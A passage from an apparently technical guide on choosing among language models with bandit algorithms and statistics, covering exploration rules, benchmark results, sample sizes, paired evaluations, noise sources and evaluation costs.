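The wins of epsilon-greedy and softmax also depend on well-chosen parameters. Kuleshov and Precup report that a badly chosen parameter raised total regret by about 20% on average, and by much more in several cases. A value that was best at one noise level could be among the worst at the next, as in their results for softmax with ten arms.

| Temperature | Regret at noise 0.01 | Regret at noise 0.1 | Regret at noise 1 |
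|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.18 | 11.4 | 112.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.85 | 8.24 | 101.9 |
| 0.05 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 87.9 |
| 0.1 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 95.4 |

At noise 0.1, softmax with a temperature of 0.1 loses 53.5, far more than the 34.0 that UCB1-Tuned loses without any tuning. Epsilon-greedy, whose best rate at this noise level was 0.005, would also lose more than UCB1-Tuned at the common default of 0.1. It would make about 100 random picks in 1,000 turns and lose about 41 to them, before counting any other mistakes. Someone who used the default would therefore conclude that UCB1-Tuned is better, the opposite of what Kuleshov and Precup concluded.

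The tuned rates are also lower than plain epsilon-greedy could safely use. Kuleshov and Precup started every arm's average at 1, the highest possible mean, for the rules that need a starting value. An untested arm then has a high average, so even a rule that almost never picks at random will try it. Copying the rate of 0.005 without these optimistic starting values would give much less exploration than the experiment had.

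Auer and colleagues found the same sensitivity. No single value of c worked reasonably well in all seven settings, and epsilon-greedy's performance fell quickly as c moved away from its best value. Only the setting with nine arms at 0.8 had a wide range of good values. UCB1-Tuned performed similarly in settings with the same gaps but different amounts of noise.

These experimenters could try many parameter values on the same kind of problem and report the best, but someone choosing among models on live traffic gets only one run. The closest substitute for repeated runs is to store a set of requests that every candidate model has answered, replay it with different exploration rates, and compare the losses. Without such data, a rule that needs no tuning has an advantage that these experiments mostly don't measure.

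### Tests on language models

Sridhar and colleagues replayed three benchmarks that hold stored answers and costs for 11 to 18 language models. For each request, a rule used a numerical summary of the text to choose one model, then received only that model's reward. They defined the reward as accuracy minus a weighted cost, limited to the range 0 to 1. They grouped the cost weights into low, medium and high, which gives nine combinations of benchmark and cost-weight group.

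The table compares the average reward of epsilon-greedy, LinUCB, linear Thompson sampling and NeuralUCB over ten trials. LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling predict each model's reward as a weighted sum of the request's features, and epsilon-greedy did the same here. NeuralUCB used the same features but predicts the reward with a neural network.

| Benchmark and cost weight | Random choice | Epsilon-greedy | Linear Thompson sampling | LinUCB | NeuralUCB |
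|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench, low | 0.451 | 0.606 | 0.651 | 0.628 | 0.634 |
| RouterBench, medium | 0.343 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
| RouterBench, high | 0.290 | 0.475 | 0.538 | 0.508 | 0.495 |
| SPROUT, low | 0.587 | 0.719 | 0.763 | 0.758 | 0.709 |
| SPROUT, medium | 0.447 | 0.614 | 0.655 | 0.656 | 0.627 |
| SPROUT, high | 0.386 | 0.566 | 0.620 | 0.611 | 0.550 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, low | 0.382 | 0.454 | 0.502 | 0.488 | 0.449 |
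| Open LLM Leaderboard, medium | 0.293 | 0.254 | 0.297 | 0.285 | 0.247 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, high | 0.189 | 0.115 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.156 |

Epsilon-greedy trailed both LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling in all nine cases, the latter by 0.04 to 0.07. Both results held when Sridhar and colleagues repeated the test with a different method of turning text into features. Epsilon-greedy had a higher average than NeuralUCB in four cases, though only the two differences on SPROUT exceeded the statistical uncertainty. Good exploration evidently doesn't make up for poor reward predictions.

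Epsilon-greedy did have some tuning. Its rate at request t was

ε_t = max(0.01, ε₀ / (1 + 0.001t)),

and Sridhar and colleagues chose the starting rate ε₀ for each benchmark from 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Over 10,000 requests, this schedule makes about 240 random picks if ε₀ is 0.1 and about 2,400 if it is 1. On RouterBench with a low cost weight, a random pick earns about 0.20 less than linear Thompson sampling does. The random picks would therefore lower the average by about 0.005 with the lowest starting rate and 0.048 with the highest. The actual shortfall was 0.046. With a high starting rate, the random picks alone could explain it. With a low one, most of it must come from worse choices on the other requests, for example because the rule seldom tried models that are good at only some kinds of request.

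In the two cases where epsilon-greedy did worse than random choice, LinUCB and NeuralUCB did too, and linear Thompson sampling did in one of them. The averages that Sridhar and colleagues list for each model suggest that the problem was broader than exploration. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the cheaper models, answered 42.3% of the Open LLM Leaderboard questions correctly at an average cost of about $0.0002. With a medium cost weight, always using it would score roughly 0.37, higher than any rule in the table. This estimate assumes that correct answers cost the same as wrong ones. The same calculation gives 0.29 for random choice, close to the measured 0.293.

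A simple rule that ignored the features and searched for the single best model might therefore have done better on that benchmark. Predicting rewards separately for each request helps only if the predictions are accurate enough.

### The case for little or no exploration

The largest comparison found that even epsilon-greedy's small amount of random exploration was often too much. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, turned more than 500 classification datasets into contextual bandit problems. The rule saw the features of an example, chose a label and learned only whether that label was right. Besides greedy and epsilon-greedy, the main contenders were:

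- *RegCB*, which uses confidence bounds
- *Cover-NU*, which maintains several policies that favor different choices
- a form of *bagging* that approximates Thompson sampling by training several predictors on resampled data

Bietti and colleagues counted the datasets on which each rule did significantly better than epsilon-greedy and subtracted those on which it did significantly worse. The table gives the difference. For the first column, they fixed all settings except the learning rate beforehand. For the second, they chose the best settings for each dataset.

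| Rule | Net wins over epsilon-greedy, fixed settings (330 datasets) | Net wins over epsilon-greedy, best settings (530 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| RegCB | 68 | 84 |
| Cover-NU | 57 | 145 |
| Greedy | 54 | 58 |
| Bagging | 17 | 86 |

Epsilon-greedy did worse than every other rule in both columns. The comparison with greedy is the most informative, because greedy is epsilon-greedy with an exploration rate of zero. Where the two differed significantly, random picks hurt more often than they helped. But the differences could be small. On one search-ranking dataset, epsilon-greedy had an average loss of 0.807 and greedy had 0.798.

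Greedy can do well in such problems because the examples vary. If a chooser predicts each model's success from the topic of the request, one model may look best for code and another for translation, so both keep receiving requests and the predictions for both keep improving. In the running example, the rule uses no features of the request, and greedy sends no requests to a model that trails, so its success in this comparison is not a reason to use it there.

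Greedy can explore too little even when requests vary. Bietti and colleagues found datasets on which this happened and Cover-NU did much better. Greedy's ranking also depended on how they coded the outcomes. It was only 7 net wins behind RegCB with fixed settings when right and wrong answers counted as losses of −1 and 0, but 64 behind when they counted as 0 and 1, respectively.

*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) compared greedy with several other rules on four real datasets, including one on warfarin dosing. Greedy was best or tied for best on three datasets but got stuck on a poor policy on the fourth. Greedy-First, a rule that starts greedy and explores only if greedy doesn't seem to be converging on the best policy, did best on the fourth dataset and was close to greedy on the others.

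Having very many arms also favors greedy. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studied problems in which the number of arms is at least the square root of the number of rounds. Greedy may drop the best arm after a bad start, but with so many arms it will probably keep another that is nearly as good. In the paper's simulations, with noise of 1 and means spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy beat UCB. Running greedy on a random subset of the arms beat all the other rules, including Thompson sampling.

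This also helps explain the reversal in Kuleshov and Precup's results, where at high noise UCB1-Tuned beat epsilon-greedy with 5 and 10 arms but lost to it with 50. The square root of their 1,000 turns is about 32, so the tests with 2, 5 and 10 arms fall below Bayati and colleagues' threshold, and the test with 50 arms falls above it.

For 10,000 requests, the threshold is 100 arms. Bayati and colleagues prove that, with K arms, T requests and success-or-failure rewards, greedy's regret is at most about the larger of K and T/K, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their theorem starts to apply at about 280 arms with 10,000 requests, so it doesn't cover a choice among four models. In a separate test with request features and 8,000 rounds, greedy did well with 300 arms but much worse with 8. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* also recommends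 greedy for problems with many arms and finds that its theoretical disadvantage shrinks in shorter runs.

Every combination of model and prompt is a separate arm, so a chooser can reach such numbers without hundreds of models. Twenty models with ten prompts each make 200 arms. If the chooser has only a few thousand requests, it makes sense to draw a random subset of these combinations and explore little after the first tries of each.

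### Which rule the conditions favor

For a choice like the running example, with few models, noisy scores and no data for tuning, these experiments favor UCB1-Tuned over epsilon-greedy, but the advantage is moderate. In Kuleshov and Precup's test with five arms and high noise, UCB1-Tuned avoided 85% of the loss from random choice, and epsilon-greedy avoided 79%. Thompson sampling is probably at least as good as UCB1-Tuned, and it handles delayed scores better.

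When the gaps between options are large, using any adaptive rule matters more than which one is used. Kuleshov and Precup also simulated a clinical trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, using data from a real trial. Among in-patients, one treatment had succeeded in 77% of cases and the other in 22%. Even though results arrived two weeks late, bandit rules would have successfully treated at least 50% more patients than random assignment. Giving every in-patient the better treatment would have raised successes by about 55% over an equal split, so a better rule could have added little.

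The table lists the conditions under which each result was obtained. "Noise" means noise relative to the gap between the best two options.

| Number of models | Noise | Horizon | Tuning data | Rule favored | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | High | 1,000 requests | None needed | UCB1-Tuned | Kuleshov and Precup |
| 10, with many weak models that differ widely or give noisy scores | Moderate | 100,000 requests | None needed | UCB1-Tuned | Auer and colleagues |
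| 2, or 10 with equally good weak models and less noisy scores | Low to moderate | 100,000 requests | True gap known, c tuned for each setting | Epsilon-greedy with a falling rate | Auer and colleagues |
| 2 to 50 | Low | 1,000 requests | Many simulated runs of the same kind of problem | Softmax, then epsilon-greedy | Kuleshov and Precup |
| At least the square root of the number of requests | High | Short for the number of models | None, apart from the subset size | Greedy on a random subset | Bayati and colleagues |
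| 11 to 18, chosen separately for each request | Varies | Thousands of requests | Past answers for setting the starting rate | Linear Thompson sampling or LinUCB | Sridhar and colleagues |
| Varies, with informative and varied request features | Varies | Varies | Similar datasets for fixing the settings | RegCB, with greedy close behind | Bietti and colleagues |

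## How many evaluations tell models apart

The size of the noise relative to the gap between the best two models determines both which rule does best and how many evaluations a reliable choice takes. The number of evaluations is easiest to calculate for a test that gives every model the same number, n, fixed in advance.

### How often the better model leads

A success-or-failure score with mean μ has variance μ(1 − μ), which is 0.1476 for A and 0.1716 for B. If the two models answer separate, randomly chosen questions, these variances add up to 0.319, and the difference between the two averages has

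standard error = √(0.319/n).

With 100 evaluations each, the standard error is 0.056, which is larger than the gap of 0.04.

The observed difference varies around 0.04 in an approximately normal distribution, and A leads whenever it is above zero. A normal variable stays above zero 95% of the time if its mean is 1.645 standard errors above zero. Setting 0.04 equal to 1.645 standard errors and solving for n gives

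n = 1.645² × 0.319 / 0.04² ≈ 540.

Someone who evaluates A and B about 540 times each and picks the one that scores higher will therefore pick A 95% of the time, if a coin flip settles ties.

### How often a test detects the difference

A *significance test* sets a higher standard. It reports a difference only if the averages are further apart than they would usually be by chance for two equally good models. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the averages must differ by at least 1.96 standard errors, so two equally good models trigger a false alarm 5% of the time. The test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size.

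For a power of 80%, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, because the observed difference falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one 20% of the time. The number of evaluations is then

n = 2.80² × 0.319 / 0.04² ≈ 1,570.

| Evaluations per model | Chance that A leads B | Chance that the test detects a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69% | 8% |
| 100 | 76% | 11% |
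| 200 | 84% | 17% |
| 540 | 95% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 61% |
| 1,570 | 99.7% | 80% |

With 540 evaluations of each model, A nearly always scores higher, but the test usually finds no significant difference. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally good.

Someone who has to pick one of the two models, and would pay the same for either, should pick the leader even if the evidence is weak. The chance of leading is the right standard for this choice. The test suits someone who already uses B and would have to rebuild a product around A, or who wants to publish a claim that A is better. In those cases, wrongly concluding that A is better does more harm than missing a real improvement.

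Both formulas use a normal approximation and need an estimate of the variance. Hoeffding's inequality, the basis of UCB1's bonus, needs neither. It guarantees that the chance of B leading is at most exp(−nΔ²), which falls to 5% at about 1,870 evaluations of each model. That is about three and a half times the 540 from the normal approximation, because the inequality has to hold for even the noisiest possible scores.

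### Smaller gaps, rare failures and more rivals

All these formulas use the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of evaluations. If B were 0.02 worse than A and the variance stayed the same, reaching a 95% chance that A leads would take about 2,160 evaluations of each model, and the test would take about 6,260 of each.

Scores vary less when nearly every answer succeeds, but the gaps between models are then usually smaller too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a model that gives unsafe answers to 1% of prompts with one that does so for 0.5%. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes 4,670 prompts per model, three times as many as for A and B, because the variance is about 21 times smaller but the squared gap is 64 times smaller. HarmBench, a widely cited safety test with 400 prompts, would detect this difference less than 19%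 of the time.

Adding C and D hardly matters in the running example, because with 540 evaluations each, C has about two chances in a million of finishing ahead of A, and D's chance is even smaller. A chooser who doesn't know this might plan for three rivals that are all as good as B. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error among the comparisons, which leaves 1.7% for each rival instead of 5%. The number of evaluations needed per model for a 95% chance that A leads all three then rises from 540 to about 900, and the number for the test rises from 1,570 to about 2,090. The correction is slightly too strict, because an unlucky set of answers from A affects all three comparisons. Allowing for this overlap reduces the 900 evaluations to about 850.

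Adding two rival models increases the number of evaluations needed by at most two thirds, far less than halving the performance gap between models does. Evaluating every model equally often still wastes many evaluations on weak models. Uneven allocation can avoid this waste.

A full ranking requires comparing every pair of models. The leaderboard in *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for systems that route requests, has 78 pairs. At a 1% threshold, 55 pairs differed significantly without correction for multiple comparisons, and 48 still did with a Bonferroni correction. Even if the two members of every pair had been equally good, the uncorrected threshold would have produced less than one false positive on average, so most of the seven pairs that lost significance probably do differ.

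### Scoring the models on the same questions

If two models answer different questions, one may get easier questions by chance. Giving both the same questions removes this source of noise. Suppose A and B are both right on 74% of questions and both wrong on 14%, A alone is right on 8%, and B alone is right on 4%. Their success rates are still 0.82 and 0.78.

For each question, the chooser subtracts B's score from A's. The result is 1 with probability 0.08, −1 with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.04 and its variance is

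0.08 + 0.04 − 0.04² = 0.118.

This replaces the 0.319 in the earlier formulas. About 200 shared questions now give A a 95% chance of leading, compared with 540 separate questions for each model, and about 580 give the test 80% power. Pairing needs fewer questions because the models tend to get the same ones wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 32% of questions instead of 12%, and pairing would not reduce the number needed.

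In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) adapted this method and several others from experimental statistics to language models. Miller calls the gain from pairing "free", since the chooser only has to compare scores question by question instead of two averages.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much models disagree across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the variance of the paired difference between two similar models was close to p(1 − p), where p is their success rate. For A, this rule of thumb gives 0.148, so the invented figure of 0.118 is somewhat optimistic. With 0.148, it takes about 250 shared questions for A to have a 95% chance of leading, and about 720 for the test.

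Pairing makes a small benchmark more informative, but the benchmark may still be too small to rank similar systems. *PolyRoute* gives 3.42 · √(d/n) as the smallest difference that a test at the 1% level detects with 80% power, where d is the share of questions on which the two systems disagree and n is the number of questions. Its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on only 3.6% of questions on average. With 322 questions, the smallest detectable difference is 3.6 percentage points, but the largest gap among the five is 2.8, so their order is uncertain.

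### Asking the same question several times

A language model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The variance of the paired difference therefore has two parts. *Question noise* comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and *answer noise* comes from the randomness of each answer. Miller's formula for the number of questions keeps them apart:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

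Here δ is the gap to detect, ω² is the question noise, σ_A² and σ_B² are the answer noise of the two models, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. For a 5% level and 80% power, z_α/2 and z_β are the 1.96 and 0.84 used above. In Miller's example, with ω² = 1/9 and no answer noise, detecting a gap of 0.03 takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. However, the example's assumptions imply that ω² should be 1/12, which lowers the 969 to about 730.

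Repeated answers reduce only the answer noise. Suppose this noise accounts for 0.080 of the 0.118 for A and B. With four answers per question, it falls to 0.020 and the total to 0.058. About 100 questions then give A a 95% chance of leading, half as many as before, but each model has to produce about 400 answers instead of 200. New questions are therefore the better use of a fixed number of calls. Repetition is worthwhile when questions are scarce, for example because an expert has to work out each correct answer.

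How much it helps to repeat each question depends on whether more of the noise comes from the answers or from the choice of questions. Wang found that answer noise is usually larger than question noise in paired comparisons. Between two training runs of one coding model, the standard error from questions was about a sixth of that from answers. There, averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per question.

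Counting repeated answers to the same question as independent evaluations understates the standard error. For example, if a model answers 100 questions ten times each, and its success rates on them are spread evenly between 0 and 1, treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.016 for the model's average, half the true value of 0.032. The chooser can avoid this mistake by averaging the ten answers to each question first, then calculating the standard error from the 100 question averages.

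Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of its answers, as an alternative to repetition. Removing the randomness may make the model always right on a question it used to answer correctly 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it answered correctly 40% of the time. This turns answer noise into question noise, which repetition cannot reduce. Wang observed this trade-off on a coding test called CRUXEval, where question noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8, with similar total noise.

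Agents aren't repeatable even at a temperature of zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Two runs at temperature zero could diverge after a few dozen words and end with opposite results.

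From the typical spread between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. At 500 tasks per run, that is about 4,500 and 18,000 attempts per agent. These numbers account only for answer noise. That many runs can establish whether one agent is better on those 500 tasks, but a claim about coding problems in general also has to allow for question noise.

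### Questions that resemble each other

Benchmarks often ask several questions about one document, and live traffic contains several requests from the same user. If a model fails one of these, it is more likely to fail the others, so each adds less information than an unrelated question would. For groups of m questions, the variance of the average grows by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1) · ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. When ρ is 0, the questions are as good as unrelated ones. When it is 1, each group counts as a single question.

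In a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between the *differences* in score. It may be lower than the correlation between one model's scores, because a document that is hard for both models has little effect on the difference. If ρ is 0.1 and the chooser asks ten questions about each document, the design effect is 1.9, so comparing A and B takes about 380 shared questions instead of 200.

Miller compared standard errors with and without an allowance for grouped questions, using results from Anthropic's models. The allowance made standard errors 10% larger on one reading test, RACE-H, and three times as large on another, DROP. On DROP, the same precision would therefore take about nine times as many questions.

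Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied school mathematics problems built from templates, each with many variants. A test of 100 problems from 100 different templates gave scores with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Error bars that ignored the templates were about as wide in the second test as in the first, so the second test's nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

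Coding tasks from the same software project were much less alike. In SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two of its 12 projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random from the whole set.

A test with very few groups gives little information about how much the groups differ. Qiu estimated the error by resampling whole projects from the test itself. With 40 tasks from two projects, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time, and with one project they never did. When Qiu instead estimated ρ from ten earlier systems' public results, the intervals contained the true score 94% to 95% of the time. Someone choosing a model can do the same before planning a test if they have old results from similar requests.

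### When there are few evaluations

The usual 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is too narrow in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it on simulated tests with known success rates. The interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%.

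Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval*, which standard software provides, or a Bayesian interval based on the Beta distributions that Thompson sampling uses. For 20 successes in 20 trials, both intervals run from about 84% to practically 100%.

The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one model is better than the other. Suppose A gets 41 of 50 questions right and B gets 39 of 50 different ones. If the chooser draws a few thousand pairs of random numbers, one from each model's Beta distribution, A's number is higher in about 69% of the pairs, so the result favors A only slightly.

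Miller relies on the normal approximation throughout, while Bowyer and colleagues prefer methods that also work with small samples. The disagreement makes little difference to the numbers calculated for A and B, which are all in the hundreds or thousands, but it matters when a new model is first tested on 20 or 50 questions, or when small groups of requests are analyzed separately. The winner's average is also likely to be somewhat too high, because luck helps decide which model wins.

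### A gap too small to matter

All these calculations use the gap between A and B, which the chooser doesn't know. If the gap might be arbitrarily small, no finite number of evaluations can guarantee a correct choice. The chooser can instead set a *tolerance*, a gap too small to matter, and plan the number of evaluations on the assumption that the best model leads by at least that much.

The idea comes from ranking and selection, a branch of statistics about picking the best of several options. In *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations* (1954), Bechhofer asked how many observations a useful ranking takes, instead of whether all options are equal. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) credits Bechhofer with the tolerance, which it describes as the "smallest mean difference worth detecting".

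The next table gives the number of evaluations needed for a 95% chance of picking the best model, assuming that its success rate is higher than every other model's by the tolerance. The models answer separate questions and have success rates near 80%.

| Tolerance | Evaluations per model, one rival | Evaluations per model, three rivals | Successes lost per 10,000 later requests by using a model that much worse |
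|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 86 | 145 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 345 | 580 | 500 |
| 0.04 | 540 | 900 | 400 |
| 0.02 | 2,160 | 3,600 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 8,600 | 14,500 | 100 |

If the true gap is smaller than the tolerance, the chance of picking the best model can be little better than guessing. The aim is then a *good selection*, meaning any model within the tolerance of the best. *Ranking and Selection with Covariates for Personalized Decision Making* (2017) aims to guarantee a correct selection when the gap is large enough and a good selection when it isn't.

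For two models, the expected loss stays small at every gap, because the chooser often picks the worse model only when the gap is small, and the mistake then loses few successes. With 540 evaluations each, the expected loss is largest when the gap is about 0.018. At that gap, the chooser picks the worse model about 23% of the time and loses 0.004 successes per request on average. At the real gap of 0.04, the expected loss is 0.002.

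*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises setting the target difference to the smallest change that would alter the decision, not to the difference one hopes to report. In a choice among models, that smallest change depends mainly on how many requests will follow. With four models, reducing the tolerance from 0.02 to 0.01 takes about 43,000 more evaluations. A gap of 0.02 amounts to at most 200 successes over 10,000 requests, which is too few to justify the extra evaluations, but it amounts to 200,000 over ten million requests.

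The chooser still needs to estimate the variance. A small pilot provides an estimate, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends adding a margin to the number of evaluations calculated from it. For success-or-failure scores, the chooser can instead assume the largest possible variance, 0.25 per model, which raises the number of evaluations needed for a tolerance of 0.04 from 540 to about 850.

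### From evaluations to live requests

Suppose that epsilon-greedy has overlooked A after an unlucky start, and that B leads with so many evaluations that its average is practically certain. Only A's variance then matters, and A needs

1.645² × 0.148 / 0.04² ≈ 250 evaluations

for a 95% chance that its average is above B's. At an exploration rate of 10%, random picks give A one evaluation in every 40 requests, so this takes about 10,000 requests. At a rate of 5% it takes 20,000, and at 1% it takes 100,000.

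These figures are much larger than the 900 requests that A needed on average to overtake B after failing its first request, because overtaking requires only that A's average be higher at some moment. The 10,000 requests are needed for a reliable comparison based on random picks alone, such as checking whether an overlooked model deserves another chance.

Splitting requests equally among the four models distinguishes them faster. It takes 540 requests per model, or 2,160 in total, and loses about 205 successes. If B kept the lead for 10,000 requests under epsilon-greedy, the loss would be about 455 successes.

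Sending the same requests to every model is faster still. The chooser copies 200 randomly chosen requests to all four models, returns the current leader's answer to the user, and scores all four answers. This takes 800 calls, 600 of them extra, and gives A the same 95% chance of finishing ahead of B if the two disagree as in the paired example. Users get no worse answers than they would without the test. The method works only if the chooser can score answers that no user sees, so it can't rely on user ratings.

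### What the evaluations cost

Evaluating a short answer may cost a fraction of a cent, but evaluating agents that search the web or write software costs far more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, at September 2025 prices. One run averaged $13 on the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on the most expensive.

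The cost also depends on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. On a web-browsing benchmark, two combinations of model and scaffold had scores that differed by two percentage points, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists two Claude models that both solved 68% of a set of coding tasks with the same scaffold, one for $506 and the other for $1,351.

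Even 21,730 attempts give limited precision, because they average only about 270 for each combination of model and benchmark. By Wang's rule of thumb, 270 shared tasks are enough to detect a gap of about 8.5 percentage points between two models that succeed about half the time. Repeating every run would improve precision, but Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) point out in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* that repetition multiplies the cost, and that a single run of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can already cost up to $2,829.

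More recent prices cover an even wider range. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.78 per task on its general index and Claude Fable 5 cost $3.25. According to *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* (The Decoder), DeepSeek V4 Flash cost less than $0.04 per task. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* (The Decoder) gives $17.79 per task for Claude Opus 5 on a test of long knowledge-work assignments.

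The table applies three of these prices to the comparison of A and B, assuming both models cost the same. Human scoring would cost extra.

| Test | Evaluations in total | At $0.04 each | At $1.84 each | At $17.79 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions, 95% chance that A leads | 400 | $16 | $740 | $7,100 |
| Separate questions, 95% chance that A leads | 1,080 | $43 | $2,000 | $19,000 |
| Same questions, significance test with 80% power | 1,160 | $46 | $2,100 | $21,000 |
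| Separate questions, significance test with 80% power | 3,140 | $126 | $5,800 | $56,000 |

Whether a test is worth its price depends on how many requests follow it and how much a success is worth. Choosing between A and B by coin toss loses 0.02 successes per request on average, while picking the leader after the cheapest test in the table loses 0.002. If a success is worth $5, the test saves 9 cents per request. At $1.84 per evaluation, it pays for itself after about 8,200 requests.

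## Dropping weak models early and knowing when to stop

The sample sizes calculated above are for tests in which every model gets the same number of evaluations, fixed in advance. In the running example, dropping models that are clearly behind can save nearly half of the evaluations. Ending the whole test as soon as the leader looks convincing requires stronger evidence than an ordinary significance test provides.

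### Why equal allocation wastes evaluations

A and B need 540 evaluations each for A to lead B with 95% probability, and giving all four models that many takes 2,160. By the same formula, A leads C with 95% probability after about 67 evaluations of each, and D after about 22. If we drop C and D after twice that many evaluations, when either is very unlikely to be ahead of A, the total falls to about 1,260.

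Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, measure how hard a choice is by adding up 1/Δ² over all the models, where Δ is the gap between a model's average and the best model's. For the best model, they use the gap to its closest rival, because its average has to be accurate enough to separate the two.

| Model | Gap used | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 625 |
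| B | 0.04 | 625 |
| C | 0.12 | 69 |
| D | 0.22 | 21 |
| Total | | 1,340 |

Equal allocation treats all four models as if they were as hard to separate as A and B, so its figure is 4 × 625, or 2,500. The gap between this figure and the difficulty sum grows with the number of weak models. Adding 16 more models like D would raise the difficulty sum only to about 1,670, but the equal-allocation figure to 12,500.

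Audibert and colleagues proved that the number of evaluations needed to find the best model is of the order of this sum, up to a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of models. Knowing the success rates hardly helps, because their lower limit applies even to a chooser who has the list of four rates and only has to work out which model has which. With just two models there is nothing to reallocate, and they find that an equal split is already best.

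### A fixed budget or a fixed error probability

A chooser can limit the number of evaluations or the probability of a wrong pick, but not both. With a *fixed budget*, the chooser sets the number of evaluations beforehand and tries to make the final pick as reliable as possible. That reliability depends on the unknown gaps in performance between the models, so the chooser can't say how likely the pick is to be right.

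With *fixed confidence*, the chooser sets a permitted error probability δ, such as 5%, and keeps evaluating until the evidence is strong enough to meet that limit. The guarantee holds for any set of models with a single best one. However, the number of evaluations is unpredictable and can be very large if the best two models are nearly equal.

According to *Open Problem* (2023), the smallest possible number of evaluations for fixed confidence is known in the limit of very small δ, but the corresponding question for a fixed budget is open.

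### Spending a fixed budget

Jamieson, Agnew and Kaftan (2018), in *Lecture 4*, of a course on adaptive machine learning, describe *successive halving*, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh proposed in 2013:

1. Divide the budget equally among the rounds. With K models, there are log₂ K rounds, rounded up.
2. In each round, divide that round's share equally among the remaining models.
3. At the end of the round, drop the half with the lowest averages.
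4. Pick the last model left.

The early rounds rest on few evaluations, but the best model survives them as long as it is in the better half.

Audibert and colleagues' own method, *Successive Rejects*, drops one model at a time. It has K − 1 phases, and by the end of phase k each remaining model has received about

(T − K) / (L · (K + 1 − k)) evaluations,

where T is the budget and L is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. For four models, L is about 1.58. The method has no settings to choose.

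The next table compares the methods in the running example with a budget of 2,000 evaluations. It shows the usual case, in which C and D are dropped first.

| Method | Evaluations of A and of B | Evaluations of C | Evaluations of D | Chance of a wrong final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 500 | 500 | 500 | 5.7% |
| Successive Rejects | 631 | 421 | 316 | 3.8% |
| Successive halving | 750 | 250 | 250 | 2.6% |

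Successive halving does best here because C and D are so far behind that dropping two models after 250 evaluations carries little risk. The early cut would be riskier if C were as good as B. The 2.6% also depends on keeping the scores from the first round. Someone who discards them compares A and B on 500 evaluations each and gains nothing over equal allocation.

Giving all remaining models the same questions helps even more. If A and B disagree as often as in the paired example, equal allocation picks the wrong model about 0.5% of the time, and successive halving about 0.1%.

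The proven guarantees are much weaker than these estimates. For Successive Rejects, Audibert and colleagues limit the chance of a wrong pick to

(K(K − 1)/2) · exp(−(T − K) / (L · H₂)),

where H₂ is a close relative of the difficulty sum. To compute it, the chooser ranks the models from best to worst, divides each model's rank by its squared gap and takes the largest result, which is 1,250 in the running example. The limit falls below 5% at about 9,500 evaluations, while the normal approximation gives about 1,700.

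### UCB-E

*UCB-E*, which Audibert and colleagues introduced in the same paper, has no phases. In each round it uses the model with the highest value of

average + √(a / n),

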